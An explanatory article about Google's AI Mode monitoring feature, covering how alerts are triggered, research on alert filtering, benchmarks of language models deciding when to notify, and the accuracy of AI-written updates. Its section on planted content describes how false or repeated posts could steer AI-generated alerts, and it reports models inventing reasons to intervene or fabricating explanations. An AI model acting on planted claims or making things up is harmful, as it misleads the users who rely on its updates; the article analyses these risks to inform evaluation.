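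Google has not disclosed which method it uses, and in June PPC Land found no technical details of how the feature works at scale. Stein's phrase "continuously check", which Schwartz quoted, could equally describe a short timer or stored matching. Wu's patent claims "monitoring" for an answer without specifying how. Judging by cost alone, Google seems most likely to use stored matching for prices and stock, and occasional full searches for vaguer requests. It would then have no single checking interval to publish.

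### What testers have found

David Nield tried the feature for Lifehacker in June 2026, when only Ultra subscribers had it. He asked for updates on the football World Cup and received none over a whole day, though he did receive a daily summary.

A shortage of news can hardly explain the lack of updates, since the tournament had started on 11 June and there were matches every day. Google also had the data. Its match results came from live sources, and users could pin the live score of a team or match they followed to their phone's lock screen, according to PPC Land's *Google's World Cup 2026 search tools go deeper than you'd expect*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Live Sports Data In Google AI Mode* documented that AI Mode itself could show live scores too. So the first two steps, publication and receipt of the data, were probably working, and the fault was probably in a later step.

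Several faults would look the same to the user. Search may not have started the task properly, or may have checked too rarely. It may have found the results but classed none as worth an alert, especially if the request did not specify which teams or what kind of news. Or the notification may have failed to reach the phone. The daily summary makes the last explanation somewhat less likely, because it shows that Google could deliver something. A summary is also easier to produce than an alert, since it is due at a set time and Search does not have to detect that anything has happened.

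A single test like this can show that the feature could fail in its first weeks, even on an easy subject with plentiful news and live data, but not how often it fails. The user missed many match results that day, but these count as only one failure if they all had the same cause, such as a task that never started. The same experience could come from a system that fails on one task in 40 or from one that fails on most tasks. Google may also have changed the feature since then.

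Nobody appears to have published a timed test since the general release on 28 September. Most coverage reports the announcement or gives advice on using the feature. Komando, for instance, gives a prompt for tracking fares and warns that AI Mode will watch only the route and dates in the request, but does not report how long an email took to arrive after a fare changed.

Such a test would not be difficult. A tester with a website could change a page at random times, set up a task to watch for the change, and record when each alert arrived. The website's logs would show when Google's crawler had visited, so the tester could separate the wait for the crawler from the wait for the check. If alerts regularly came a few minutes after the crawler's visits, that would suggest stored matching. If the gap varied evenly between nothing and an hour, Search would probably be running an hourly timer.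 Testing reliability would take a fair number of trials. Even if Search caught 59 changes in a row, the tester could only just conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it misses fewer than one in 20.

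## Deciding what deserves an alert

When Search finds something new, it has to decide whether to tell the user. A finding deserves an alert if it matches the request (relevance), adds to what the user has already heard (novelty), and matters enough to interrupt them (importance). Google has not explained how AI Mode makes this decision. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their systems often struggled to outperform a baseline that sent no alerts.

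### Relevance, novelty and importance

Suppose a user asks AI Mode to tell them when a film gets a release date. On Monday the studio announces 12 March, and forty sites report it. A system that tests only for relevance would send forty alerts, although the last 39 would contain nothing new. An interview with the film's composer published the same day is new but unrelated to the request. On Wednesday a site reports that the film will open a day earlier in Iceland. That is relevant and new, but a user in Leeds would probably not want an alert about it.

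On Friday the studio postpones the film to 18 June. The user would certainly want to know, but the report may differ from Monday's by little more than a date. A system that measures novelty by text similarity could discard Friday's report as a repeat. It might also send a second alert about Monday's news because one site had reworded it.

Comparing the information in the texts is safer. *Overview of the TREC 2016 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Lin, Roegiest and colleagues, 2016), which describes a test of push notifications, counts a later post as novel if it has substantive information that the earlier one lacked. The order matters under this rule. If a two-line notice comes first, a long article that also names the cast is novel, but if the article comes first, the notice is redundant. To apply the rule, Search would have to keep a record of what it has shown each user, and that record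 would not include what they had heard from friends.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and often included one copy without its partner. The paper's detector, which looks for shared runs of five words, recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles rewritten by a language model.

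Comparing names worked better. If nearly all the people, places and organisations in a report already appear in an earlier one, the later report is probably a rewrite. This test separated the rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it caught only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with an earlier one.

Copies also cause trouble when a report is false. If one site invents a release date and others repeat it, waiting for a second source before sending an alert only helps if the system can detect that the repeats are not independent. Metales and colleagues gave language models 80 false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of them after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical ones, a difference that could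 be due to chance. It accepted all the claims when the three reports used different wording, but none when a note said that the three identical reports were reprints of one wire story. AI Mode uses a newer Gemini model, which may behave differently, but the result suggests that a system should identify copies before it uses a model to judge whether a claim is true.

Importance is the hardest of the three tests to define because it depends on why the user asked. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) describes a system that picks leads for journalists by asking a language model to consider timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal. General appeal is a poor guide for a monitoring task, since a new noodle bar may matter only to people who live near it. Users can largely define importance themselves by naming an exact condition, as with cheap flights.

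### False alarms and missed events

Precision is the share of alerts that the user wanted, and recall is the share of wanted events that produced an alert. If Search sends ten alerts and four are false alarms, precision is 60%. If it also misses two events, it has caught six out of eight, so recall is 75%. Each measure is easy to maximize on its own, since Search could get perfect recall by sending an alert for every new page, or perfect precision by sending a single alert that the user was almost certain to want.

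High precision is difficult because few new pages deserve an alert, so even a small error rate on the rest can produce most of the alerts. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 new pages deserve one. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly passes 1% of the rest sends 18 good alerts and about 100 bad ones.

In general, if p is the share of pages that deserve an alert, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly passes, then:

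precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Pages that deserve an alert, out of 10,000 | Share caught | Share of other pages wrongly passed | Good alerts | Bad alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 20 | 100% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 90% | 0.02% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

Catching every wanted page barely improves precision, the share of alerts that are wanted. Cutting the share of unwanted pages that trigger an alert to a tenth raises precision from 15% to 64%, but it falls back to about 15% if wanted pages are also ten times rarer. A filter that works well for news of a popular footballer could therefore be very annoying for someone waiting for news of a minor one.

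Search could also run a second check on whatever passes the first. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 16 of the 18 good alerts and one of the 100 bad ones would remain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because different filters often make mistakes on the same pages.

These figures count pages, but users care about events. If forty sites report the film's release date, Search needs to catch only one of them to send the alert. Even a filter that caught one relevant page in ten would have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one of the forty if its mistakes were independent. The real chance would be lower because many of the forty share the same text. If a restaurant opening appears on a single blog, the same filter would have only a 10% chance of catching it. A strict filter can therefore work for film news but would miss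 many restaurant openings.

### Topic Detection and Tracking

Topic Detection and Tracking, a project sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, was an early attempt to measure these errors. *Topic Detection and Tracking Pilot Study* (Allan, Carbonell and colleagues) divided the problem into three tasks: splitting a broadcast into stories, spotting the first story about a new event, and finding later stories about an event from a few examples. The second task tested novelty and the third tested relevance, but none tested the ability to judge a story's importance.

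From 1998 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran yearly evaluations. It assumed that 2% of stories would be on the topic and counted a miss as ten times as costly as a false alarm:

cost = 10 × miss rate × 0.02 + 1 × false-alarm rate × 0.98

A system that always answered "no" would miss everything and get an error score of 0.2. NIST divided every score by 0.2, so this system would score exactly 1 and better systems would score lower. Allan, Harding and colleagues report in *Taking Topic Detection From Evaluation to Practice* that the best systems at grouping stories by event reached about 0.3. One of them missed 28% of the stories on a topic and had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%.

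That was far better than doing nothing, but the result was helped by the assumption that 2% of stories were wanted. With 200 wanted stories in 10,000, a filter with those error rates would send 144 good alerts and 29 bad ones. With only 20 wanted stories, it would send about 14 good alerts and 30 bad ones.

First stories were much harder to detect. The system in Allan, Lavrenko and colleagues' *Detections, Bounds, and Timelines* compared each story with every earlier one and declared it new if none was similar enough. It scored 0.81, not much better than doing nothing. One reason is that a story is new only if it matches no earlier topic, so each earlier topic adds a chance of a false match. With 1,000 topics and a 0.1% chance of a false match for each, about 63% of new stories would match an earlier topic by accident.

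The researchers calculated that methods for following topics would have to become 20 times better before a first-story detector built on them was accurate enough for most uses, and they saw little reason to expect that. Monitoring is an easier version of the problem because a task only has to compare a finding with what one user has already heard about one request.

Good test scores also did not carry over to real use. When Allan, Harding and colleagues used their system in a tool for intelligence analysts, it produced groups of nearly 1,000 almost unrelated stories. Lists of sports teams, company names and weather reports had accidentally linked them. The researchers largely fixed this by comparing each new story with the average of a group, a method that had done worse in the official tests.

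### Push notifications at TREC

NIST also organises the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test their systems on the same task. Its Real-Time Summarization track, which ran from 2016 to 2018, is the closest controlled test of the decision AI Mode makes. Each system monitored about 1% of public Twitter posts in real time and selected those that matched a list of interests, such as new poll results for the 2016 US presidential election. A post had to be on topic, new to the user and delivered promptly.

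The first test ran for ten days in August 2016, and 18 groups entered 41 versions of their systems. Each version could send at most ten posts a day for each interest, a rough limit on how many people would tolerate. The posts went straight to the phones of 13 judges, mostly students at the University of Waterloo, who had chosen interests from a list. They marked each post as relevant, redundant or not relevant, and only posts marked relevant counted towards the main precision score. The judges could ignore a notification that came at a bad moment, much as people can with real alerts.

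NIST's assessors scored 56 of the interests separately after the test. A highly relevant post got 1 point, a relevant one half a point, and a repeat or irrelevant one nothing. Each day's score was the average for the posts sent.

The organisers called days with nothing to report "silent days". On the main measure, a system scored a perfect 1 for a silent day if it sent nothing and 0 if it sent even one post. Because 131 of the 560 combinations of interest and day were silent, a system that never sent anything would have scored 0.2339 overall, which Lin and colleagues found "surprisingly competitive". To beat that score, a system had to gain more on eventful days than it lost by sending posts on silent ones.

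This rule was severe, because it penalized one stray post as heavily as ten. Under another version of the measure, every system scored 0 on silent days, whether or not it sent posts. Someone who hates interruptions would prefer the first version, while a flat hunter who must not miss a listing might prefer something closer to the second.

Lin and colleagues expected slower systems to do better, because they could gather more evidence before sending a post, but found no clear relationship between delay and quality. Even systems that waited until the end of the day to compile a digest did not do better overall. If the same is true of AI Mode, sending alerts later would not necessarily make them more accurate.

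By 2018 the number of entries had fallen to 14, submitted by six groups, but 51 judges made 26,150 judgments. *Overview of the TREC 2018 Real-Time Summarization Track* (Sequiera, Tan and Lin, 2018) reported a top precision of 91%, but the entry that achieved it sent only eight posts in 12 days. The next best entry sent 1,836 posts and reached 56%. For nine of the 14 entries, fewer than half of the judgments were "relevant".

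Most of the rejected posts were off topic. For the entry with 56% precision, the judges marked posts as irrelevant 2,385 times and as redundant only 84 times. TREC's delivery system kept the redundant count down by removing exact duplicates, but relevance was still a more serious problem than novelty.

A separate contest for daily email digests had even more days with nothing relevant to report. Sending an empty digest every day would have scored 0.7557 on the strict measure, and only two of 11 entries beat that, both with 0.7561. On a more lenient measure, nine of the 11 beat the empty digest. TREC then ended the track.

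### Language models that decide when to speak up

When the user gives a clear condition, language models now generally do better than a system that never sends an alert. The best evidence comes from *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which set models 100 monitoring tasks on working imitations of ten websites. In one task, a model had to report when a share price reached $500. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happened and the correct response was to keep waiting, so a model that never reported anything would have completed 20% of the 100 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed up to 75%.

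The result depended heavily on how the model waited. In one set-up, the model chose how long to pause before looking at the page again. In the other, a small program compared the page with an earlier copy every second and showed the model only the parts that had changed, and the model judged whether they met the condition. The table gives the share of tasks completed in the standard ten-minute runs; the last row is calculated.

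| Model and method | Event never happens | Watch and report | Must also act on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, shown changes | 95% | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, timed pauses | 70% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, shown changes | 95% | 63% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, timed pauses | 100% | 53% | 14% |
| Never reports | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With timed pauses, GPT-5.4 sometimes ended the task early and reported that it had found nothing. In AI Mode, that would be a pointless but not misleading alert. The older GPT-4o had no false alarms with timed pauses, but it completed only about half of the tasks that required it to watch and report.

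GPT-5.4 also handled conditions that depend on an earlier state, such as 100 more likes rather than 100 likes in total. It did slightly better on such tasks, while GPT-4o did much worse, at least when it was shown only the changes. GPT-5.4's result is encouraging for requests like "back in stock".

These tests were still much easier than real monitoring. The event happened in 80 of the 100 tasks, while someone waiting for a restaurant to open may go weeks without news. One false alarm in 20 quiet ten-minute runs is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in a task that lasts months. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75% to 69% with the better method and from 68% to 56% with timed pauses. They had also removed ambiguous cases of the kind real users will run into. In one task about a failing payment system, they replaced background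 messages about a broken checkout page because a sensible reader might have linked the two.

Models do worse when nobody has given them a condition. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that follow what someone does on a computer and decide for themselves when to offer help. On its own, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, had 99% recall and 15% precision because it offered help almost constantly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered help less often, but their recall was only 71% and 52%, respectively.

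Liu and colleagues then added a much smaller program to decide when to call the language model and which files or web pages to point it to. Precision for Qwen3-8B rose to 57%, with 97% recall. Across 14 models, a combined measure of precision and recall rose by an average of 16.7 points. Timing accounted for only a small part of this gain. When the researchers let the model respond to every event but kept the other changes, the average fell by just 3.2 points, so most of the gain must have come from better context and instructions.

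Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model more restrained. *ProAgentBench* (2026) gives the example of a user with several browser tabs open. When the model answered directly, it correctly judged that the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it speculated that so many tabs might cause information overload and wrongly decided to step in. A monitoring system could make the same mistake by inventing a reason why the Iceland release date might matter to someone in Leeds.

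Importance is also hard to measure. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software and found that language models acting as judges often confused the quality of an assistant's work with whether it would keep the user's trust. A model could therefore give a good mark to an accurate alert about a trivial event, even if the alert would annoy the person who receives it. Liu and colleagues also used a model as the judge, so their precision figures may not match users' own judgments.

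Following a topic over a long period has produced weaker results. *Narrative Shift Detection* (2025) applied statistical methods to almost 800,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2009 to 2023 and found 68 points at which coverage of a topic changed. A Llama model then classified each change as a shift in how the story was told or only in its content. It classified 60 of the 68 as shifts in how the story was told, partly by making up explanations. It described real shifts well but was poor at recognising when there was none. A model asked to monitor a topic for important changes could report them too often for the same reason.

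TREC has returned to the subject this year with a track called Change Detection. TREC describes a user who follows one topic through a daily inbox where nearly every document is irrelevant. Each topic comes with several questions, such as where companies are making semiconductors. According to TREC's *Change Detection 2026 guidelines*, systems receive 1,000 news articles a day and cannot look ahead. Their main task is to rank the questions by how important that day's news is to each.

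The track tests judgments of importance more directly than the earlier evaluations did, though no results appear to be public yet. It covers only part of the problem AI Mode faces, because a system can rank the day's news correctly without deciding whether any of it is worth an alert.

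## Whether the written update is right

An alert can match what the user wanted and still get the facts wrong. Google Alerts sends a headline and a link, and the user reads the page. AI Mode sends what Google calls a "synthesized update", as Li reported in June. It chooses sources, combines them, and writes its own account of what happened. This saves the user work when the details are scattered, for example when a restaurant's opening date is on a blog and its menu is on social media. But the update can also contain a mistake that is on none of the pages it links to.

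### How an update can go wrong

Suppose a user asks to hear when a band announces a concert in Leeds. A fan posts an invented date on a forum, and AI Mode repeats it. Opening the link does not expose the error, because the page contains the same false date. A source can also be false without its author meaning to deceive anyone. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of chatbots by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes Gemini answering a serious question about Elon Musk by quoting a satirical radio segment as if it were news.

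The model can also misread an accurate source. Gemini told the BBC's testers that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, when the new law banned only selling and supplying them. A user who opened a page about the law would have had to read it fairly closely to spot the error.

Presenting old news as new is a particular danger for monitoring, because an alert implies that something has just happened. Microsoft's Copilot wrote in an answer to the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing an article from 2006. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each still named Francis as the current pope, even though Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

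Sometimes the linked page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes an overview that listed AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, though none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. Such a claim may well be true, but the user can't confirm it from the cited pages.

Finally, the model can mix up two similar people or products. If a tent comes in two-person and three-person versions, an update might report the smaller tent's price under the larger one's name. ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it credited Ukraine's president with a remark by his economy minister, although the page it cited named the right speaker. These errors are easy to overlook because the price or remark is real and only the name attached to it is wrong.

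### Which model writes the update

A more capable model should make fewer of these mistakes, but Google has not disclosed which model writes the updates. The most likely candidate is AI Mode's default model, though in August 2026 it was unclear which model that was. According to PPC Land, Search Engine Journal had reported that the default worldwide was Gemini 3.5 Flash, while people who tested the model menu, including Glenn Gabe, said it was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for most users. Google does not name the default in its documentation, and an earlier version of its help page calls the ordinary option only "Fast".

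Both reports could be right if Google changed the default over the summer or gave different models to different users. The difference matters because Google's Lite models are cheaper to run and generally less capable. Paying subscribers could also select Gemini 3.7 Flash in English from 14 August, but it is unclear whether their monitoring tasks would use the model they selected.

Google has since released Gemini 4, which may have replaced all of these in AI Mode. Even if Google named the model, its scores on tests of factual recall would be a poor guide to the accuracy of its updates, because a model that rarely makes up answers on those tests can still misread a restaurant's opening date on a web page.

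Results for the Gemini app do not necessarily apply to AI Mode either, even though both run on Gemini models. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reported in October that AI Mode avoided naming the winner while the Gemini app named Joe Biden. The answer also depended on the user's apparent location. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) collected reports of AI Mode answering normally for people connecting through Taiwan, France and Canada. Google called the problem a technical gap, but Molloy objected that nobody outside the company could check this.

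### What tests of AI answers have found

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurate monitoring updates are. The closest evidence concerns AI Overviews, which also draw on Google Search, and chatbots that answer questions about the news.

For a study by the EBU and BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Gemini's rate was much higher than the others', at 76%, mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

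These rates probably overstate the problem today. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has replaced several times since. The testers also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, an unusual instruction that may have caused extra sourcing errors. The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% about six months earlier. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures when it called for new rules on AI in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

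The share of answers with problems varied widely by subject. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Monitoring tasks are more often like the earthquake question, because the user is waiting for facts to change.

More recent chatbots handle new events better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), which used questions drawn from BBC articles, found that leading chatbots were surprisingly accurate on emerging news. More than 70% of their errors occurred because they retrieved the wrong source or failed to find the relevant material. If AI Mode is similar, more of its wrong updates will come from poor retrieval than from misreading sources. The test was easier than monitoring in one respect, because a reliable article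 with the answer always existed. AI Mode may alert a user waiting for a product launch when only rumours are online.

Three studies in 2026 checked AI Overviews against the pages they cited. The AI company Oumi ran one for the *New York Times*, using difficult factual questions (described in Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Xu and colleagues used searches trending in the United States. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions and compared the answers with criteria written by physicians.

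| Study | What it checked | Findings on facts | Findings on sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 2,709 chatbot answers on news, 2025 | 20% had a significant accuracy problem | 31% had a significant sourcing problem |
| Webb | 1,609 AI Overviews on factual questions, early 2026 | 91% answered the question correctly | 67% of claims had support |
| Xu and colleagues | 7,491 AI Overviews on trending searches, March–April 2026 | A cited page contradicted 2.7% of claims | 89% of claims had support |
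| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474 AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | 22% made an error physicians had warned of, where they had named one | About 57% of cited statements had support |

The share of claims with support varies so widely partly because the studies used different methods and questions. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that the links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues searched the full text of every cited page they could read. On health searches alone, Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims, compared with 57% in Agnoli and colleagues' study, where the questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case. An update about one recent event is probably closer to an answer to a short trending search, so the higher figure is the better guide, though about half of those searches were about sport.

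A Google spokesman said the Oumi study had "serious holes" because the OpenAI question set it used contained errors and did not reflect real searches, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Webb replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's corrected version of the questions. The objection about real searches is stronger, since few people use Google to answer deliberately obscure quiz questions.

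Oumi also found that the newer model's answers were correct more often but harder to verify. On the 158 questions it could compare, correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. With so few questions, the true size of the second increase could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 percentage points.

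An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its cited pages supported it, and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the model answers mainly from what it learned in training. That could work for advice on a common illness, but not for a restaurant that opened last week, which the model never encountered in training. An unsupported sentence in an update is therefore more likely to be a guess.

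A correct update may look wrong by the time the user opens the link. Xu and colleagues found that weather pages had often changed before their program read them, so the program penalized temperatures that Google had probably reported accurately. If an update gives a tent's price as $70 and the shop's page shows $90, the user can't tell whether AI Mode misread the page or a sale has ended.

Omissions are a less visible problem. Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost. An update could correctly report that concert tickets are on sale but leave out that only fan club members can buy them.

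In 2026, Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested AI Mode and AI Overviews using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Google's AI gave substantially different answers to more than four in ten history questions when the testers repeated the search. Different answers can both be right, but a monitoring task that varied this much might send a second update that contradicted the first when nothing had changed. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reported that right and wrong answers sounded similarly confident, so an update's tone would not warn readers that it was wrong.

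### When the mistake arrives as a notification

Apple has already had to suspend a feature that put AI-written errors into notifications. In late 2024, iPhones with its Apple Intelligence software began condensing groups of notifications into a line or two. That December, the BBC complained about a summary of its headlines containing the false claim that the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. In early January 2025, another summary reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps that month and brought them back later in the year with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

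The BBC's headlines were correct, so the errors came entirely from shortening them. The faulty summaries also appeared under the BBC's name on the screens of people who had not asked a question. AI Mode has the advantage that the user has chosen the subject. Its updates also have links and come from Google, so a reader is less likely to blame a publisher for the wording. But a notification has little room for text, and a model can easily drop a word like "reportedly" when it shortens a sentence.

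A small error rate becomes noticeable over many updates. At Xu and colleagues' rate of 2.7% per claim, an update that makes two claims has about a 5% chance of contradicting a page it cites. If p is the chance that an update contains an error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n updates is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each update has a 5% chance of containing an error, a user who receives 20 updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one with an error. The chance is 23% after five updates and 92% after 50. Cutting the error rate to 1% would reduce the chance over 20 updates to 18%.

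However, errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If AI Mode has confused two tents, it may get every update about them wrong. In the extreme case, where 5% of tasks always produce wrong updates and the others never do, someone who receives 20 updates from one task has only a 5% chance of seeing an error, but in that case all 20 updates would be wrong. Xu and colleagues' data suggest that errors do cluster somewhat. They found no support for 11% of claims, and an average overview made about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread independently, about 22% of overviews of that length would have none, but 42% of overviews actually had none. Differences in length explain part of the gap. The 64% figure is therefore more realistic for one update from each of 20 unrelated tasks than for 20 updates from the same task.

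How much harm an error does depends on whether the user checks the update. No published study seems to compare how often people check alerts with how often they check answers they have just requested. Checking is uncommon even for requested answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that users rarely check AI Overviews against their sources, and that people trust a model's answers more when they include citations. Links may therefore make an update more convincing to people who never open them.

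Users are likely to check alerts even less than they check answers to questions they have just typed. Someone who has just typed a question is thinking about the subject and can ask a follow-up. An alert may arrive weeks after the user set up the task, while they are cooking dinner and have no other search results in view. Suppose 5% of updates are wrong, and the user opens the links in a random quarter of them and spots every error there. Over 20 updates, the chance that the user misses at least one error is still 53%.

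For many tasks, though, the user has to visit the source anyway. Someone buying the tent has to open the shop's page, which shows the price and the model. But a landlord could read an update about the law on tenants' deposits, believe it, and change a contract without opening anything. Whether users check an update probably depends more on the type of task than on whether the news arrived as an alert or an answer.

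### Planted content and Google's defences

Google's monitoring covers forums and social networks, where anyone can post. People normally find a false post through Google only when they search for the subject. With monitoring, the post could trigger notifications to everyone with a matching task, which gives people a new reason to write false posts. A seller could invent a restock to attract visitors, or a shareholder could start a rumour to move a share price. There appear to be no public reports of this happening with AI Mode's monitoring so far.

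Google's AI answers do use such sources, but studies disagree on how much. In the Oumi test, Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Common Sense Media found that forums and social posts supplied more than a quarter of citations. Xu and colleagues found that social networks, forums and YouTube made up 14% of citations, compared with 50% of the links on the first page of ordinary results, so by that measure AI Overviews are more selective.

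A BBC podcast host showed that even self-published blog posts could influence AI Overviews, according to Shopifreaks' *Google’s AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026). Well-funded publishers are also a concern. Reporters Without Borders found that AI chatbots served content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

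Monitoring is more exposed to false claims than ordinary search because it looks for new information. Thousands of correct pages contradict a false claim about the height of Everest, but there may be none yet to contradict one about a concert announced an hour ago. One person can also post the same claim under several names, and language models tend to rate a claim as more credible when it is repeated, as the tests with invented people showed.

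Google described its defences in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), published when AI Mode launched. AI Mode relies on Search's ranking systems to find good pages and on its anti-spam systems to keep out bad ones. During training, Google rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support. Google was also extending its protections against satire from AI Overviews to AI Mode. In May 2026 it added violations involving AI Overviews and AI Mode to its spam policies, PPC Land reported, and it enforced those policies again in an August update.

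The ranking systems may protect monitoring less than they protect search. They can use a page's reputation, including links from other sites, but a new page has had little time to earn one. How fully AI Mode uses the ranking systems is also uncertain. PPC Land noted that experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested AI Mode draws on a faster retrieval system with lower-quality results, but Google has not confirmed this.

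Google also said that AI Mode would generally show ordinary links when confidence in an AI answer was low, and that this was more likely for current events. This safeguard is an awkward fit for monitoring because many monitoring tasks follow current events. Google could apply the same rule by sending only a link whenever the evidence was weak, and the user would spend just a few seconds reading it. Google has not said whether monitoring works this way.

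Google acknowledges that AI Mode may, in rare cases, confidently state false information, and its help page advises users to check important information in more than one place. A user who opens the link in an update and compares the date, name and price would catch most misreadings, but not a planted post, because the page would match the update. To catch a planted post, the user needs a second source that did not get its information from the first.

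## What the user controls: suggestions, notifications and stored history

Each update takes some effort to check, and users can limit that effort by choosing which tasks run and when alerts may interrupt them. They also have some control over what Google stores. Google has documented its data settings in detail but has published little about the controls for monitoring. In August 2026, when only subscribers had the feature, Google's index of Search help articles had a page on creating a Google Alert and one on buying things in AI Mode, but none on monitoring.

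### Who starts a task

Google has described two ways to start a monitoring task in AI Mode. Users can request a task, deciding what to monitor and writing the condition, or accept one that Google suggests. Nothing Google has announced indicates that monitoring tasks start by default, which would mean that Google starts them without asking and runs them until the user stops them.

A suggested task may fit the user's needs less well than one they write themselves. Someone looking at a $90 tent might ask for an alert when the price falls below $75. If they instead accept a suggestion to track price drops, perhaps without thinking about a threshold, a fall to $89 would meet the condition. Google has not explained whether users can edit a suggestion before accepting it or turn suggestions off altogether.

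Suggestions are useful because many people will not know that monitoring exists. Someone who has just found that a console is sold out, for example, is very likely to want an alert, and a suggestion reaches them at that moment.

Suggestions could also leave people with more tasks than they remember. If someone accepts six suggestions a month and the tasks never expire, they will have 72 after a year. If each task then produces one alert every two weeks, they will get 36 alerts a week, or about five a day.

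Google has already used its app to send people AI Mode content they had not requested. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending Push Notifications That Go To AI Mode Searches* (2025) reported in October that some users were getting notifications that opened a search in AI Mode. One of them, Glenn Gabe, got notifications on topics in the news and suspected that Google would count each tap as a new query. Two months later, the same site's *Google Discover Notifications That Go AI Mode Responses* (2025) complained that the notifications looked like news alerts but opened an AI-written answer instead of the expected article. It guessed that Google had chosen the subjects from its writer's reading in Google News and Discover, the app's feed of recommended stories.

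These notifications were on by default, since nobody had asked for them or accepted a suggestion. The reports come from a few people who follow search professionally, and they don't show how many users were affected or whether Google still sends such notifications. But if requested alerts and unrequested promotions arrive from the same app, a user who gets annoyed and silences the app will lose both, even though the monitoring task may keep running.

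Google has also been pressing people to share more data with AI Mode. In November 2026, *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2026) described a pop-up that urged users to connect more of their Google apps. Users had to press a button to continue, so the pop-up was a suggestion, but Schwartz still found it "a bit extreme".

### Whether alerts save attention

The argument that monitoring saves attention has three premises:

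1. Without monitoring, people would check for the news repeatedly.
2. The alert replaces those checks.
3. The alert costs less attention than the checks did.

Suppose a person would have made n checks that cost c minutes each, and monitoring replaces a share s of them. If Search sends a alerts and each costs d minutes, including the time it takes to get back to what the person was doing, then:

minutes saved = nsc − ad

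Someone who checks the price of a tent twice a day for a month makes 60 checks. If each check takes half a minute and monitoring replaces three quarters of them, it saves 22.5 minutes. Ten alerts that take a minute each would reduce the saving to 12.5 minutes. Someone who would have checked only once a week could save two minutes at most, and the same ten alerts would leave them eight minutes worse off.

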